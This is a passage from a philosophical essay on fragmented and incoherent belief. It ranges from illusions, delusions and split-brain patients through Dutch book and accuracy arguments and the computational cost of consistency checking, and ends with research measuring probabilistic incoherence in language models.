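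They also suggest that when two fragments with inconsistent contents become active together, the mind makes them consistent by deleting the weaker belief or moving it to another fragment. They call this idea speculative. If it is right, most human incoherence is like Lewis's, and people can remove it once something brings the beliefs together. But if the mind only moves the weaker belief, the contradiction may return.

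### Illusions that survive knowledge

Illusions are much more resistant to reasoning than ordinary memories are. Helton (2015), in *Two Worlds, One Mind*, points out that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to perception researchers who have seen them countless times. Similarly, viewers of a short animated film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944 see simple shapes as chasing and fleeing from one another, although they know that the shapes have no intentions. The effect persists over time and across cultures.

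At any given moment these barriers are close to total, but only for particular pieces of knowledge. Helton distinguishes a state that some of a person's thoughts cannot rationally change from a state that none of their thoughts can rationally change. The illusions show only that some thoughts have no effect. Experience may also shape vision over time, since there is evidence that people who grew up among buildings with fewer sharp corners don't experience the Müller-Lyer illusion.

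As with the stick, reasoning cannot remove the impression, but people can still decide not to trust what they see. Even on the Skywalk, many visitors walk to the middle despite their fear.

Illusions are therefore good evidence of encapsulation, but weaker evidence of contradictory beliefs. When an appearance survives contrary evidence, Helton takes that as a reason to think it belongs to perception. Quilty-Dunn thinks perception also produces beliefs that last as long as the appearance does. Both predict that the lines will keep looking unequal, so more demonstrations of the illusion will not settle who is right.

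### Attempts to change implicit attitudes

Implicit attitudes are automatic evaluations that psychologists usually infer from the speed or pattern of people's responses, without asking them directly. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, gives the example of Sue, who is committed to racial justice but sees a Black man's neutral behaviour as aggressive. If Sue unconsciously believes that Black men are aggressive, that belief may contradict what she sincerely says, but if she only associates Black men with aggression, she has no second belief to contradict her stated one.

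These attitudes are easy to change briefly. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues published a test of nine ways to reduce implicit racial preferences, with more than 6,000 participants. All nine worked immediately, but none had an effect when the researchers retested people several hours to several days later. Most of the methods were exercises, such as imagining a vivid story, and did not give people arguments, so the results are weak evidence about whether reasons can change an implicit attitude.

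Work by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson suggests that reasons can sometimes change implicit attitudes. Participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses, and formed a negative implicit impression of him. They then learned that the houses were on fire and that he had gone in to rescue children. Their implicit impressions became positive, which is hard to explain if such attitudes don't respond to what people learn. But this was a new impression of a stranger, whereas people may have acquired a racial stereotype over decades.

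Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that a change might not last if the mind stores many copies of the same attitude in different fragments, because an exercise may alter only the copy that is active at the time. Bendaña argues that fragmentation can in this way explain the oddities of implicit attitudes while treating them as beliefs.

This barrier would be unusual. Reasoning could reach any one copy in the right circumstances, but the person would have to repeat the reasoning in every setting where a copy might become active. Sue's attitude would then not be permanently out of reach, but she could not correct it quickly.

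### Delusions that resist correction

Sullivan-Bissett describes Glen, who has the Capgras delusion and believes that an impostor has replaced his daughter. His belief comes from a strange experience he has when he looks at her. It persists even though the supposed impostor knows things that only his daughter could know and nobody else suspects her.

Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, argues that we should expect some failures like this. A mind with limited time could never check every new belief against all the others, so Stephens thinks it divides the work among encapsulated systems that use quick, approximate methods. Such a mind would usually work well enough, but it would end up with some beliefs it couldn't revise and some inconsistencies it couldn't remove. Stephens cites research on delusions and distorted memories as support.

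However, the persistence of a delusion does not show that it is isolated. Glen may be aware of the evidence against his belief and explain it away, for example by deciding that the impostor has studied his daughter's life. In that case the evidence does reach the belief, but he weighs it badly. He could even change his other beliefs to fit the delusion, which would make him coherent but badly wrong.

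Some delusions also weaken with cognitive therapy. In 2021 Daniel Freeman and colleagues reported a trial with 130 patients who had long-standing delusions that other people meant to harm them. About half received cognitive therapy for six months, and the rest spent a similar amount of time in friendly conversation with a therapist. At the end, the patients who had received cognitive therapy were less convinced of their delusions than the others, by an average of about 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

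The barrier in these patients was therefore partial, and some could get past it with time and support. It is less clear that they did so by reasoning, because the therapy also addressed worry and sleep, and helped patients test their fears by entering situations they had avoided. The trial doesn't show that the same approach would help someone like Glen, particularly if his delusion came from brain damage.

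### Split brains

The most literal division of a human mind comes from surgery. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The right half first receives what a person sees to the left of where they are looking, while the left half usually controls speech.

In experiments by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, split-brain patients were briefly shown a picture to the left of where they were looking. They often said that they had seen nothing, but could pick out the matching object by touch with their left hand, which the right half of the brain mainly controls. The patients may have believed both that there had been a picture and that there had not. If so, they came closer to the agent with two stores than anyone else described here.

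In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues published tests of two patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, and the patients' responses were much more unified than the classic experiments would suggest. Both could report, in words or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in view and where. But they could not tell whether two pictures on opposite sides were the same, so some of what they saw remained divided.

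A small remaining connection may also make a large difference. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported brain scans of patients who had had this surgery. Activity in the two halves of the brain was much less coordinated after a complete cut, but looked close to normal when about a centimetre of fibres remained at the back.

Even patients with a complete cut can pass information between the two sides of the brain through deeper connections, by seeing what their left hand is doing, or by hearing what they themselves say. These routes resemble the notes that the agent with two stores might leave for itself. The barrier in these patients is severe and may be partly permanent, but it is not total. The other evidence in people also doesn't show two complete stores of belief with no route between them.

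### One believer or two

A mind that is divided severely enough may be two believers who merely disagree. The same possibility arose for the agent with two stores. If a split-brain patient is two believers, no one in the experiment has contradictory beliefs.

Philosophers disagree about how many minds these patients have. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits what they do. Elizabeth Schechter argues that each patient has two minds but is only one person. On Schechter's view, whether anyone is incoherent depends on whether beliefs belong primarily to minds or to people. If they belong to minds, the experiment reveals a disagreement between two minds in one person.

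One reason to count a single believer is that the two halves of a patient's brain shared decades of experience before the operation and presumably still agree about nearly everything that matters in the patient's life. On Davidson's approach, this kind of overlap makes it sensible to interpret someone as one mind with a local fault.

But agreement can't be enough, since identical twins might agree about nearly everything and still be two believers. To count as one believer, a patient's two halves must also live one life with one body. Outside the laboratory, patients usually walk, cook and keep appointments without one side interfering with the other. When the beliefs on both sides serve the same plans, there is good reason to attribute all of them, including the few that clash, to one person.

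By this standard, the agent with two stores could be one believer if it pursued the same long-term projects under both stores and the stores differed only about p. It would look more like two believers if it had different projects under each store and, whenever control switched, undid the work it had done under the other. Many cases would fall between these, and there may be no exact point at which an incoherent believer becomes two believers who disagree.

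Anyone who hopes to avoid the charge of irrationality by counting two believers faces a difficulty. Suppose a surgeon could deepen the division in someone with contradictory beliefs until each side counted as a separate believer. The contradiction would disappear without either side learning anything or changing its mind. The comparison with the injury that divides Lewis's beliefs is imperfect, though, because he is still one person after the injury and we can ask whether he is irrational, while nobody would have both beliefs after the surgery.

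## What incoherence between fragments costs, and what removing it costs

If a deeper division turned one incoherent believer into two coherent ones, the practical results might be the same, since one body would still act on two conflicting views and face the consequences. Many arguments for coherence appeal to such consequences, measured in either money or accuracy. Suppose an agent has two fragments, a high fragment in which its credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7 and a low fragment in which that credence is 0.4.

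### A certain loss

Frank Ramsey observed in 1926 that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, a bettor can offer them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that together lose them money whatever happens. The agent with two credences in rain is open to a Dutch book if it treats each credence as a fair price. When using the high fragment, it will pay £0.70 for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. When using the low fragment, it will sell the same ticket for £0.40. A bettor can take the other side of both trades and gain £0.30 whether or not it rains.

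| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket the agent buys for £0.70 | +£0.30 | −£0.70 |
| Ticket the agent sells for £0.40 | −£0.60 | +£0.40 |
| Total | −£0.30 | −£0.30 |

The bettor doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Each trade is also acceptable under Elga and Rayo's rule that an agent should choose by the credences of the fragment it is using.

The loss is certain only if both tickets affect the same pool of money. If each fragment had its own money, its trade would be a gamble that might pay off. A married couple could disagree about the rain in the same way, and a bettor who traded with both could take £0.30 from their joint account. David Christensen used a couple like this in 1991 to question what such losses show, since nobody thinks spouses are irrational merely for disagreeing.

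The bettor must also be able to trade with the agent at both fragments' prices. If the high fragment guides only the agent's choice of clothes and the low fragment guides everything the agent buys and sells, the bettor can trade only at £0.40. Similarly, even if each glance at the stick in water produces a belief that it is bent, a viewer who knows about refraction will bet that it is straight.

Because the fragments share a purse, the agent's balance can reveal the division. If it rains, the agent using its high fragment remembers paying £0.70 and collecting £1, so it expects to be £0.30 better off, but it finds that it is £0.30 worse off. If it kept accounts, it could work out that it must have made another trade. Its two stores are therefore completely isolated from each other only if it can't check its balance or can't draw conclusions from what it finds.

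### Whether the loss shows irrationality

An agent could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and a rich agent might not mind it, but neither fact seems to make the agent's beliefs more rational. Many defenders of Dutch book arguments therefore treat the loss as a symptom of irrationality rather than its cause. On their view, the underlying fault is that the agent values the same ticket at both £0.70 and £0.40. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", and an agent can have it even if no one ever offers it a bet.

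A designer can protect an agent from certain loss without making its credences coherent. Suppose the designer adds a rule that the agent never pays more than £0.55 for such a ticket and never sells one for less. Nobody can then make a certain profit from it, although its credences are still 0.7 and 0.4. The rule makes the agent miss some trades that look good from one fragment or the other, but the fragments don't have to interact.

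If the loss is only a symptom, though, the betting argument can't settle whether coherence is required across fragments. Someone who thinks coherence is required only within fragments can agree that the agent puts two different prices on the same ticket but deny that this is a fault, because neither fragment contains both prices.

Being open to a guaranteed loss doesn't always show that someone is irrational. Suppose the mathematician has a credence of 0.9 that the axioms and the conjecture are all true. Someone with the trillion-line proof could sell the mathematician a ticket for £0.90 that pays £1 if they are all true. The ticket can never pay, because the proof shows that the axioms contradict the conjecture. Nobody knows all of logic, so everyone is open to bets like this, but few people would conclude that everyone is irrational.

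The bettor in the rain example knows no more logic than the agent but, unlike the agent, can reach both fragments. In both examples the bettor has an advantage that the agent could not get by thinking harder. The loss shows that something is wrong with how the agent works, and roughly how much the fault costs. Defenders of the whole-agent requirement will add that this fault, unlike poor eyesight, lies in how the agent's beliefs fit together, and so is a fault in its rationality. That is a reasonable use of "rationality", but it depends on their view that rationality concerns the agent's whole state of mind, and the £0.30 loss adds no support for that view.

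The judgement changes if the agent can stop the loss by reasoning. Suppose reconciling the two credences would take an hour's thought, and the agent values that hour at £5. If the incoherence loses it £0.30 a day, the savings would exceed £5 on the seventeenth day. An agent that knew this and still did nothing for a year would be managing its affairs badly.

### A certain loss of accuracy

Another argument replaces money with accuracy. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and measure the error of a credence by squaring its distance from the truth. If it rains, the two fragments together have an error of

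(0.7 − 1)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45

The agent would do better with a credence of 0.55 in both fragments, whatever the weather.

| Credences in the two fragments | Total error if it rains | Total error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The improvement is 0.045 in both cases, which is no coincidence. For any two credences *a* and *b* with average *m*, and with *v* for the truth (1 or 0),

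(*a* − *v*)² + (*b* − *v*)² = 2(*m* − *v*)² + (*a* − *b*)²/2

The last term is the inaccuracy that disagreement adds. It depends only on the gap between the credences and shrinks quickly as they get closer. A gap of 0.3 adds 0.045, but a gap of 0.01 adds only 0.00005. James Joyce published a general argument of this kind in 1998, showing that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible situation.

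This argument assumes that both fragments' errors count together, just as the betting argument assumes that their gains and losses do. When the agent is using the high fragment, it expects an error of 0.21 if that fragment's credence in rain stays at 0.7, and 0.2325 if it moves to 0.55. When using the low fragment, it expects an error of 0.24 if that fragment's credence stays at 0.4, and 0.2625 if it moves to 0.55. From either fragment, the compromise looks worthwhile only if the other fragment's accuracy counts too, so two strangers who disagreed about the rain would not have this reason to compromise.

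The argument also doesn't settle what the agent should believe. Only a shared credence between about 0.53 and 0.57 is certain to have a lower total error than the divided credences of 0.7 and 0.4, but the evidence may fully support one of the fragments. If a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent, the agent should have a credence of 0.7 in both fragments. Its total error would then be 0.98 if the day stayed dry, compared with 0.65 for the divided agent.

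### The cost of searching memory

An agent has to find a disagreement among its beliefs before removing it. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) argues that philosophers have ignored how hard this is. People can work with only about six items, such as random words, at a time, and they lose each one within half a minute unless they repeat it. Everything else they know is in long-term memory, where it has little or no effect on what they do until they recall it. They recall things by searching a small part of that memory.

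Cherniak illustrates the drawback with the discovery of penicillin. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming's discovery, many microbiologists knew that mould causes clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing. But they seem to have kept the first fact in a mental file on laboratory contamination and the second in a file on theory, and they did not consider that mould might release something that stops bacteria from growing. People can fail to notice inconsistent beliefs in the same way.

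People have too many beliefs to check every combination for inconsistency. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) estimates that an adult's general factual knowledge contains about 100,000 items. Comparing every pair, at one pair a second, would take about 158 years. Within a file of 1,000 items, the same check would take less than six days. Even the longer search would miss Lewis's mistake about Princeton, because no two of his three beliefs contradict each other. Checking every set of three among the 100,000 items, at one set a second, would take more than five million years.

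Cherniak therefore thinks people need minimal rationality, the ability to make some, but not all, of the useful inferences from their beliefs and to remove some, but not all, of the inconsistencies among them. Someone who could do none of this would not act as if they had beliefs, and no human could do all of it.

This is a strong case for dividing memory into files, but a weaker one for leaving any particular contradiction alone. Cherniak also describes a man called Smith who lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol, but he has thought of the match only as a source of light. The filing system works well in general, but it failed here, and briefly searching one more file would have been worth the effort.

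### How hard it is to check for consistency

An agent who has found the relevant beliefs may still have to work out whether they can all be true. One method is to write a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsity for the simple statements that make up the beliefs. The table has four lines for two independent statements, eight for three, and 2ⁿ for *n*.

Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check about 1.8 × 10⁴¹ lines, too few to finish the table for 138 statements, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. The current estimate of the universe's age is about 13.8 billion years, which would reduce the largest table the computer could finish by only one statement.

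The calculation shows that truth tables are far too slow, but there are faster methods. Suppose someone believes p₁, that if p₁ then p₂, that if p₂ then p₃, and so on up to p₁₃₈, but also believes that p₁₃₈ is false. They can find the contradiction in 137 steps by following the chain. The important question is whether some method is fast for every set of beliefs.

Nobody knows whether there is a fast way to test if a set of statements built with "and", "or" and "not" is consistent. Here "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. It is easy to check whether a proposed combination of truth and falsity works, but finding one that works may not be. Computer scientists call this problem NP-complete, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would provide one for all of them. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was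 still open in December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* for the blog *Computational Complexity*. Fortnow believes there is no such method but does not expect to live to see a proof.

Computer scientists used to have a more precise conjecture about how hard the problem is. In the version known as 3-SAT, each statement offers three alternatives, such as "it is raining, or it is windy, or it is not cold". The exponential time hypothesis said that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of simple statements. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026, and Anthropic soon published its own refutation. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method has a running time of

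(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

where *m* is the number of three-part statements and O hides constant factors. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for any fixed *c*. It still grows much faster than any fixed power of *n*, so P versus NP remains open.

The discovery makes no difference to a mind of realistic size. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the method is exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ simple statements and clauses, which includes every problem that could fit in a computer's memory. For Cherniak's 138 statements, it would be no better than checking every possibility.

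Existing programs are much more useful. The standard ones try out a value for one statement, follow its consequences, and record the cause of any contradiction to avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new method will never beat them in practice. He also notes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely meet a problem of this kind that they can't solve unless they look for one. Worst-case results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary beliefs are too hard to check. But they show that no known method is fast for every possible set of beliefs, so a requirement of full consistency may sometimes demand more than any available reasoner could do.

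Beliefs that involve "all" and "some" are harder still. As Cherniak points out, Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every set of such statements, what follows from them. Nor can any procedure decide, for every such set, whether it is consistent. A proof that P equals NP would not change this.

None of this excuses the agent in the rain example, since anyone can see at once that 0.7 and 0.4 are different. That agent has difficulty connecting the fragments, whereas the mathematician would need too long a chain of reasoning.

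### Trading coherence for accuracy

Removing incoherence takes time for searching and checking, and it can also make judgements less accurate. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people with limited abilities sometimes have to choose between a way of thinking that produces more accurate judgements and one that produces more coherent ones. *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* (Daoust 2022) reports one of his examples, which concerns two rules for comparing options.

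A lexicographic rule compares two options by the most important clue and moves to the next clue only if they tie exactly. A semilexicographic rule also treats small differences as ties. Suppose you want to know which of three towns has the most people, and you have only a rough count of houses and the number of schools.

| Town | Houses counted | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 3 |
| B | 540 | 5 |
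| C | 480 | 7 |

Under the lexicographic rule, you would make three coherent judgements: A is larger than B, B is larger than C, and A is larger than C. Now suppose you ignore differences of less than 100 houses, because your count could easily be wrong by that much. You would judge by the schools that B is larger than A and C is larger than B, but by the houses that A is larger than C. These three judgements can't all be true. Yet if C is the largest town and A the smallest, two of them are right, while all three of the coherent judgements are wrong.

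The semilexicographic rule won't always do better. If the count of houses was accurate, ignoring small differences would throw away good information. The example also supports using the rule more than it supports holding the beliefs that result. Thorstad distinguishes norms for inquiry, which depend on all its benefits and drawbacks, from the epistemic norms that apply to beliefs. So you could be right to use the quick rule and still end up with incoherent beliefs about the towns, and you ought to revise those beliefs if you noticed the cycle.

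In Syndicate's symposium on Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's standard for inquiry is too demanding to defend much of the apparently biased thinking it is meant to defend. The same worry applies to divided minds. If an inquiry is rational only when it has the best overall results, leaving two fragments unconnected is rational only when no other use of the thinker's effort would have had better results. Smith's failure to think of the match as a flame would not meet that standard, and neither would many less dramatic failures.

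### When an imperfect agent should stay incoherent

Daoust's main example is Anna, who knows that the chance of P is 0.6 but can't lower her credence in P below 0.8. She can choose any credence she likes in not-P. To be coherent, she would have to choose 0.2. But the chance of not-P is 0.4, and a credence of 0.4 gives her a lower expected error, measured as before:

| Credence in P | Credence in not-P | Expected error |
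|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

Daoust concludes that Anna should choose 0.4 and be incoherent. This doesn't contradict Joyce's result, which guarantees only that some coherent pair of credences is more accurate whether or not P is true. One such pair is 0.7 in P and 0.3 in not-P, but Anna can't lower her credence in P to 0.7.

Daoust compares her to someone whose ideal plan is to visit their grandmother on Sunday and call ahead to say so. If they know they won't visit, calling ahead only makes things worse. Similarly, coherence may be valuable as part of an ideal state of mind but harmful to someone who can't reach the rest of it.

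The example is partly an objection to Worsnip, who holds that people should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when they deliberate. Worsnip could reply that Anna has some obligation to be coherent but that accuracy outweighs it. Daoust answers that outweighed obligations usually still have some force, as when someone breaks a promise for a good reason and feels uneasy, but Anna has no reason to feel uneasy about her choice. This answer is not decisive, because people's feelings are an uncertain guide to their obligations.

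Another reply is that coherence is required only of people who can revise the relevant credences, much as on the remediability view. Daoust objects that this changes the subject, because the requirements that philosophers such as Broome and Kolodny discuss include no condition about what the agent can do. But a case like Anna's may be a good reason to change those requirements.

Daoust assumes that Anna's mind is completely transparent to her, with no fragmentation. An agent with isolated fragments can't make Anna's choice, because it doesn't know that its credences differ. An engineer who could alter only one fragment would have to choose for it. Suppose a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 40 per cent. One fragment has a credence of 0.4 in rain, and the other has a credence of 0.7 that the engineer can't change. Raising the lower credence to 0.7 would make the agent coherent,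 but would increase its total expected error from 0.57 to 0.66.

The change would also cost the agent money. The bettor can now take £0.30 from it for certain. After the change, nobody could be certain of a profit, but a bettor who had seen the forecast could sell each fragment a ticket for £0.70. The agent would pay £1.40 for the two tickets and get back £0.80 on average, so it would lose £0.60 on average, twice what it loses now.

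## Incoherence in artificial agents and whether reasoning removes it

Researchers can examine and change artificial systems more directly than they can a person's mind, where nobody can read the credences in each part and reset one of them. With an artificial system, they can put the same question to many identical copies, retrain the system and test it again. Most of this research concerns language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers have measured how well these models' answers fit together and, in some cases, what makes them fit better.

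### Whether artificial systems have beliefs

On a dispositional account of belief, a system believes p if it is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if p were true. On an interpretationist account, such as Davidson's, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer makes good sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing systems qualify on both accounts, because neither requires a particular internal structure. Their main example is the language agent, which combines a language model with a written record of observations, goals and plans. One such agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents and used their suggestions, which is hard to explain unless it wanted the party and had beliefs about the guests. If belief also involves dispositions to have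 conscious experiences, as Schwitzgebel holds, an agent without consciousness is at most a borderline believer.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, add the condition that a belief is defective if it is false. Training on text alone rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true, so they think that a model with no other training has no beliefs and cannot be irrational. But developers usually train models further, and if they reward truthful answers, the model's internal states can acquire truth as their aim. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the model must then meet the same standards of coherence as people.

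They also propose a way to measure a model's credence in p. Ask whether p is the case, and let A be the probability that the model assents and D the probability that it dissents. Its credence is then

A / (A + D)

A model that would say yes with probability 0.6, say no with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question has a credence of 0.75. This definition does not guarantee that a model's credences in p and not-p add up to 1, so they can be incoherent. Anyone who thinks models have no beliefs can treat the findings below as facts about the models' answers, which raise no question of irrationality.

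### Seven models and the law of total probability

Suppose a newspaper reports that a textile plant will not close this year, and you don't know whether the newspaper is careful or careless. You could estimate the chance of closure directly. You could also estimate it once for a careful newspaper and once for a careless one, then weight the two by how likely each is. By the law of total probability, the results should agree:

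P(closure) = P(careful) × P(closure if careful) + P(careless) × P(closure if careless)

In one item from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, the correct figures are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked each of seven recent models 1,590 such questions, in separate calls so no model saw its other answers. Every call about an item included the same records, such as the newspaper's past reports. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the combined one in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

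A gap can come from unstable answers as well as from judgements that conflict. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Gaps of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 would average zero, which suggests instability. Gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 would suggest that the model's judgements really disagree. With *r* for the average gap on an item and *s*² for the variance between wordings, the persistent gap is

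√(average of *r*² − *s*²/3)

The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. "Persistent" therefore means that the incoherence survives rewording, not that nothing could remove it.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Persistent gap clearly above zero? | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No | 500 |
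| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors and covers fewer items, so it can exceed the average gap. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's remains when the wording changes. Asking GLM several times and averaging its answers would remove much of its incoherence, but the same method would remove less of Gemini's.

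The two most coherent models reasoned the least. Other differences between the models might explain this, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led a model to reason more did not have reliably larger or smaller gaps. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero.

This is evidence that thinking longer about each question separately does not make the answers consistent. It is weak evidence about whether a model could reconcile its answers if it saw them side by side, because Potash never showed them to it. DeepSeek's answers to one problem suggest that it might be able to. Asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from, DeepSeek answered 0.6735. That was the success rate among batteries that technicians had charged slowly,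 most of which came from one line. In other calls, DeepSeek gave the correct share of batteries from each line and the correct success rate for each. The right answer, 0.605, follows from those figures by one line of arithmetic.

Incoherent answers also tended to be less accurate. Where the gap was above 0.5, a model's direct answers were off by 2.2 to 4.8 times as much, on average, as its coherent ones. But replacing the direct answer with the combined one would not reliably have improved accuracy, because for every model the combined answer was closer to the truth less than half the time.

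### Stated probabilities, bets and branches

A model's reports of its beliefs might be coherent even when its decisions are not. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, compared reports and decisions in nine models. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average. In each domain, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses to each of 500 cases, of which three were reports of how likely something was and 13 were decisions.

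Many of the decisions came in matching forms. A model might have to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least one third, decide whether to screen when missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test, or choose whether to take a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. Someone who only wants the best average result should use a threshold of one third in all three. At a credence of 0.4, the bet is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, so a model that reports 0.4 and declines the bet looks incoherent.

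Smolin and Wilder tried to predict all of a model's responses to a case from a single hidden number, which they treated as the model's credence. This worked well for the most capable models. The credence inferred from a model's reports correctly ranked pairs of cases for its decisions roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and cred
ences inferred from decisions predicted reports about as well. Weaker models were less predictable, and often had a higher probability threshold for accepting a bet than for making an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Risk aversion could explain that difference even if their credences were coherent.

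If a model used one fragment of its beliefs for talking and another for betting, two hidden numbers should predict its responses better than one. Smolin and Wilder tested this and found no improvement. Their tasks therefore show little sign of a division like that in Stalnaker's chess player, who plays well but gives terrible advice.

They found more division between copies of the same model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about a case five separate times without stating a probability. They then started five new copies from each piece of reasoning, and each copy gave a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case was due to differences between the pieces of reasoning. Reasoning made copies of a model disagree, whereas Lewis's reasoning brought his fragments together. No copy had access to another's reasoning, so none could detect the disagreement.

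### Training a model against a bettor

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) measures incoherence by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a model's credences, as in a Dutch book. The bettor may combine only a few related claims at a time. If a model has a credence of 0.93 in both a claim and its negation, a bettor could sell it a ticket on each for £0.93, with each ticket paying £1 if it wins. Only one ticket would win, so the bettor would keep £0.86, or £0.43 per ticket.

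Dragonevskiy also shows that training on text can produce such incoherence even if it works perfectly. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts p and half from an author who denies it. The first writes formally 70 per cent of the time, and the second writes informally 70 per cent of the time. The chance that the next claim about p is an assertion is then 0.7 after a formal passage and 0.3 after an informal one. A model that has learned these patterns exactly will give p a credence of 0.7 when someone asks formally and 0.3 when someone asks informally. As with the two prices for a rain ticket, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit from the gap, in this case £0.40.

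Each credence is correct as a prediction of the text. But the style of a user's question is not evidence about p, so more text of the same kind will not remove the incoherence. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a model with only this training has no beliefs, and its incoherence becomes a fault only when developers also train it to be truthful.

In a first experiment, Dragonevskiy measured incoherence in four small models. When each model answered in a single format, the typical profit a bettor could make from its incoherence was below 0.05, the preset threshold for abandoning the project. A later analysis of the results showed more incoherence between formats. A bettor who compared answers to a yes-or-no question in Russian with answers to a true-or-false question in English would have made an average of 0.15 per ticket from the smallest model and 0.06 from the largest. The largest model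 also gave almost certain answers to nearly everything, so its low incoherence within a format was not evidence of good judgement.

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model to reduce the bettor's profit. In two of the first four runs, it became coherent in a useless way, either by giving everything a credence near 0.5 or by being consistently certain without regard to the truth. The next version added a penalty for inaccurate credences. The model had to minimize

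task error + 0.3 × guaranteed profit + 0.5 × (credence − truth)²

where truth is 1 or 0. The results on claims outside the training data were much better.

| Training | Typical profit from a claim and its negation | Average profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and the accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, the accuracy penalty and the bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

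Accuracy on factual questions was 85 per cent with the full method and 83 per cent with training on facts alone. The accuracy penalty did not improve consistency across formats, so the improvement in consistency came from the bettor. A similar experiment on a model from another developer also succeeded, but a model about five times larger lost most of its accuracy on facts in one run in four.

Dragonevskiy replaced an untrained model's credences with the nearest coherent ones, without retraining it. Accuracy rose from 53 to 61 per cent on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50 to 47 per cent on pairs that expressed one claim in two ways. A model can therefore become more coherent but less accurate, like Daoust's Anna, who can't lower one of her credences.

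### Facts that models could use in only one direction

Some failures leave a belief missing instead of producing a contradiction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model named the composer 97 per cent of the time, but it could almost never supply a name from a description when the training data had put the name first. The failure disappeared when the fact was in the prompt. It resembles that of Jack, who could give Beatrice Ogden's flat number from her name but not her name from the number.

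Later work has found ways around this limit. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a newer model in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The model still scored near zero after ordinary training, but almost perfectly when its prompt contained the whole dataset. They then had a model draw inferences from the training data. Training on the original data plus these inferences gave similarly high scores. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data.

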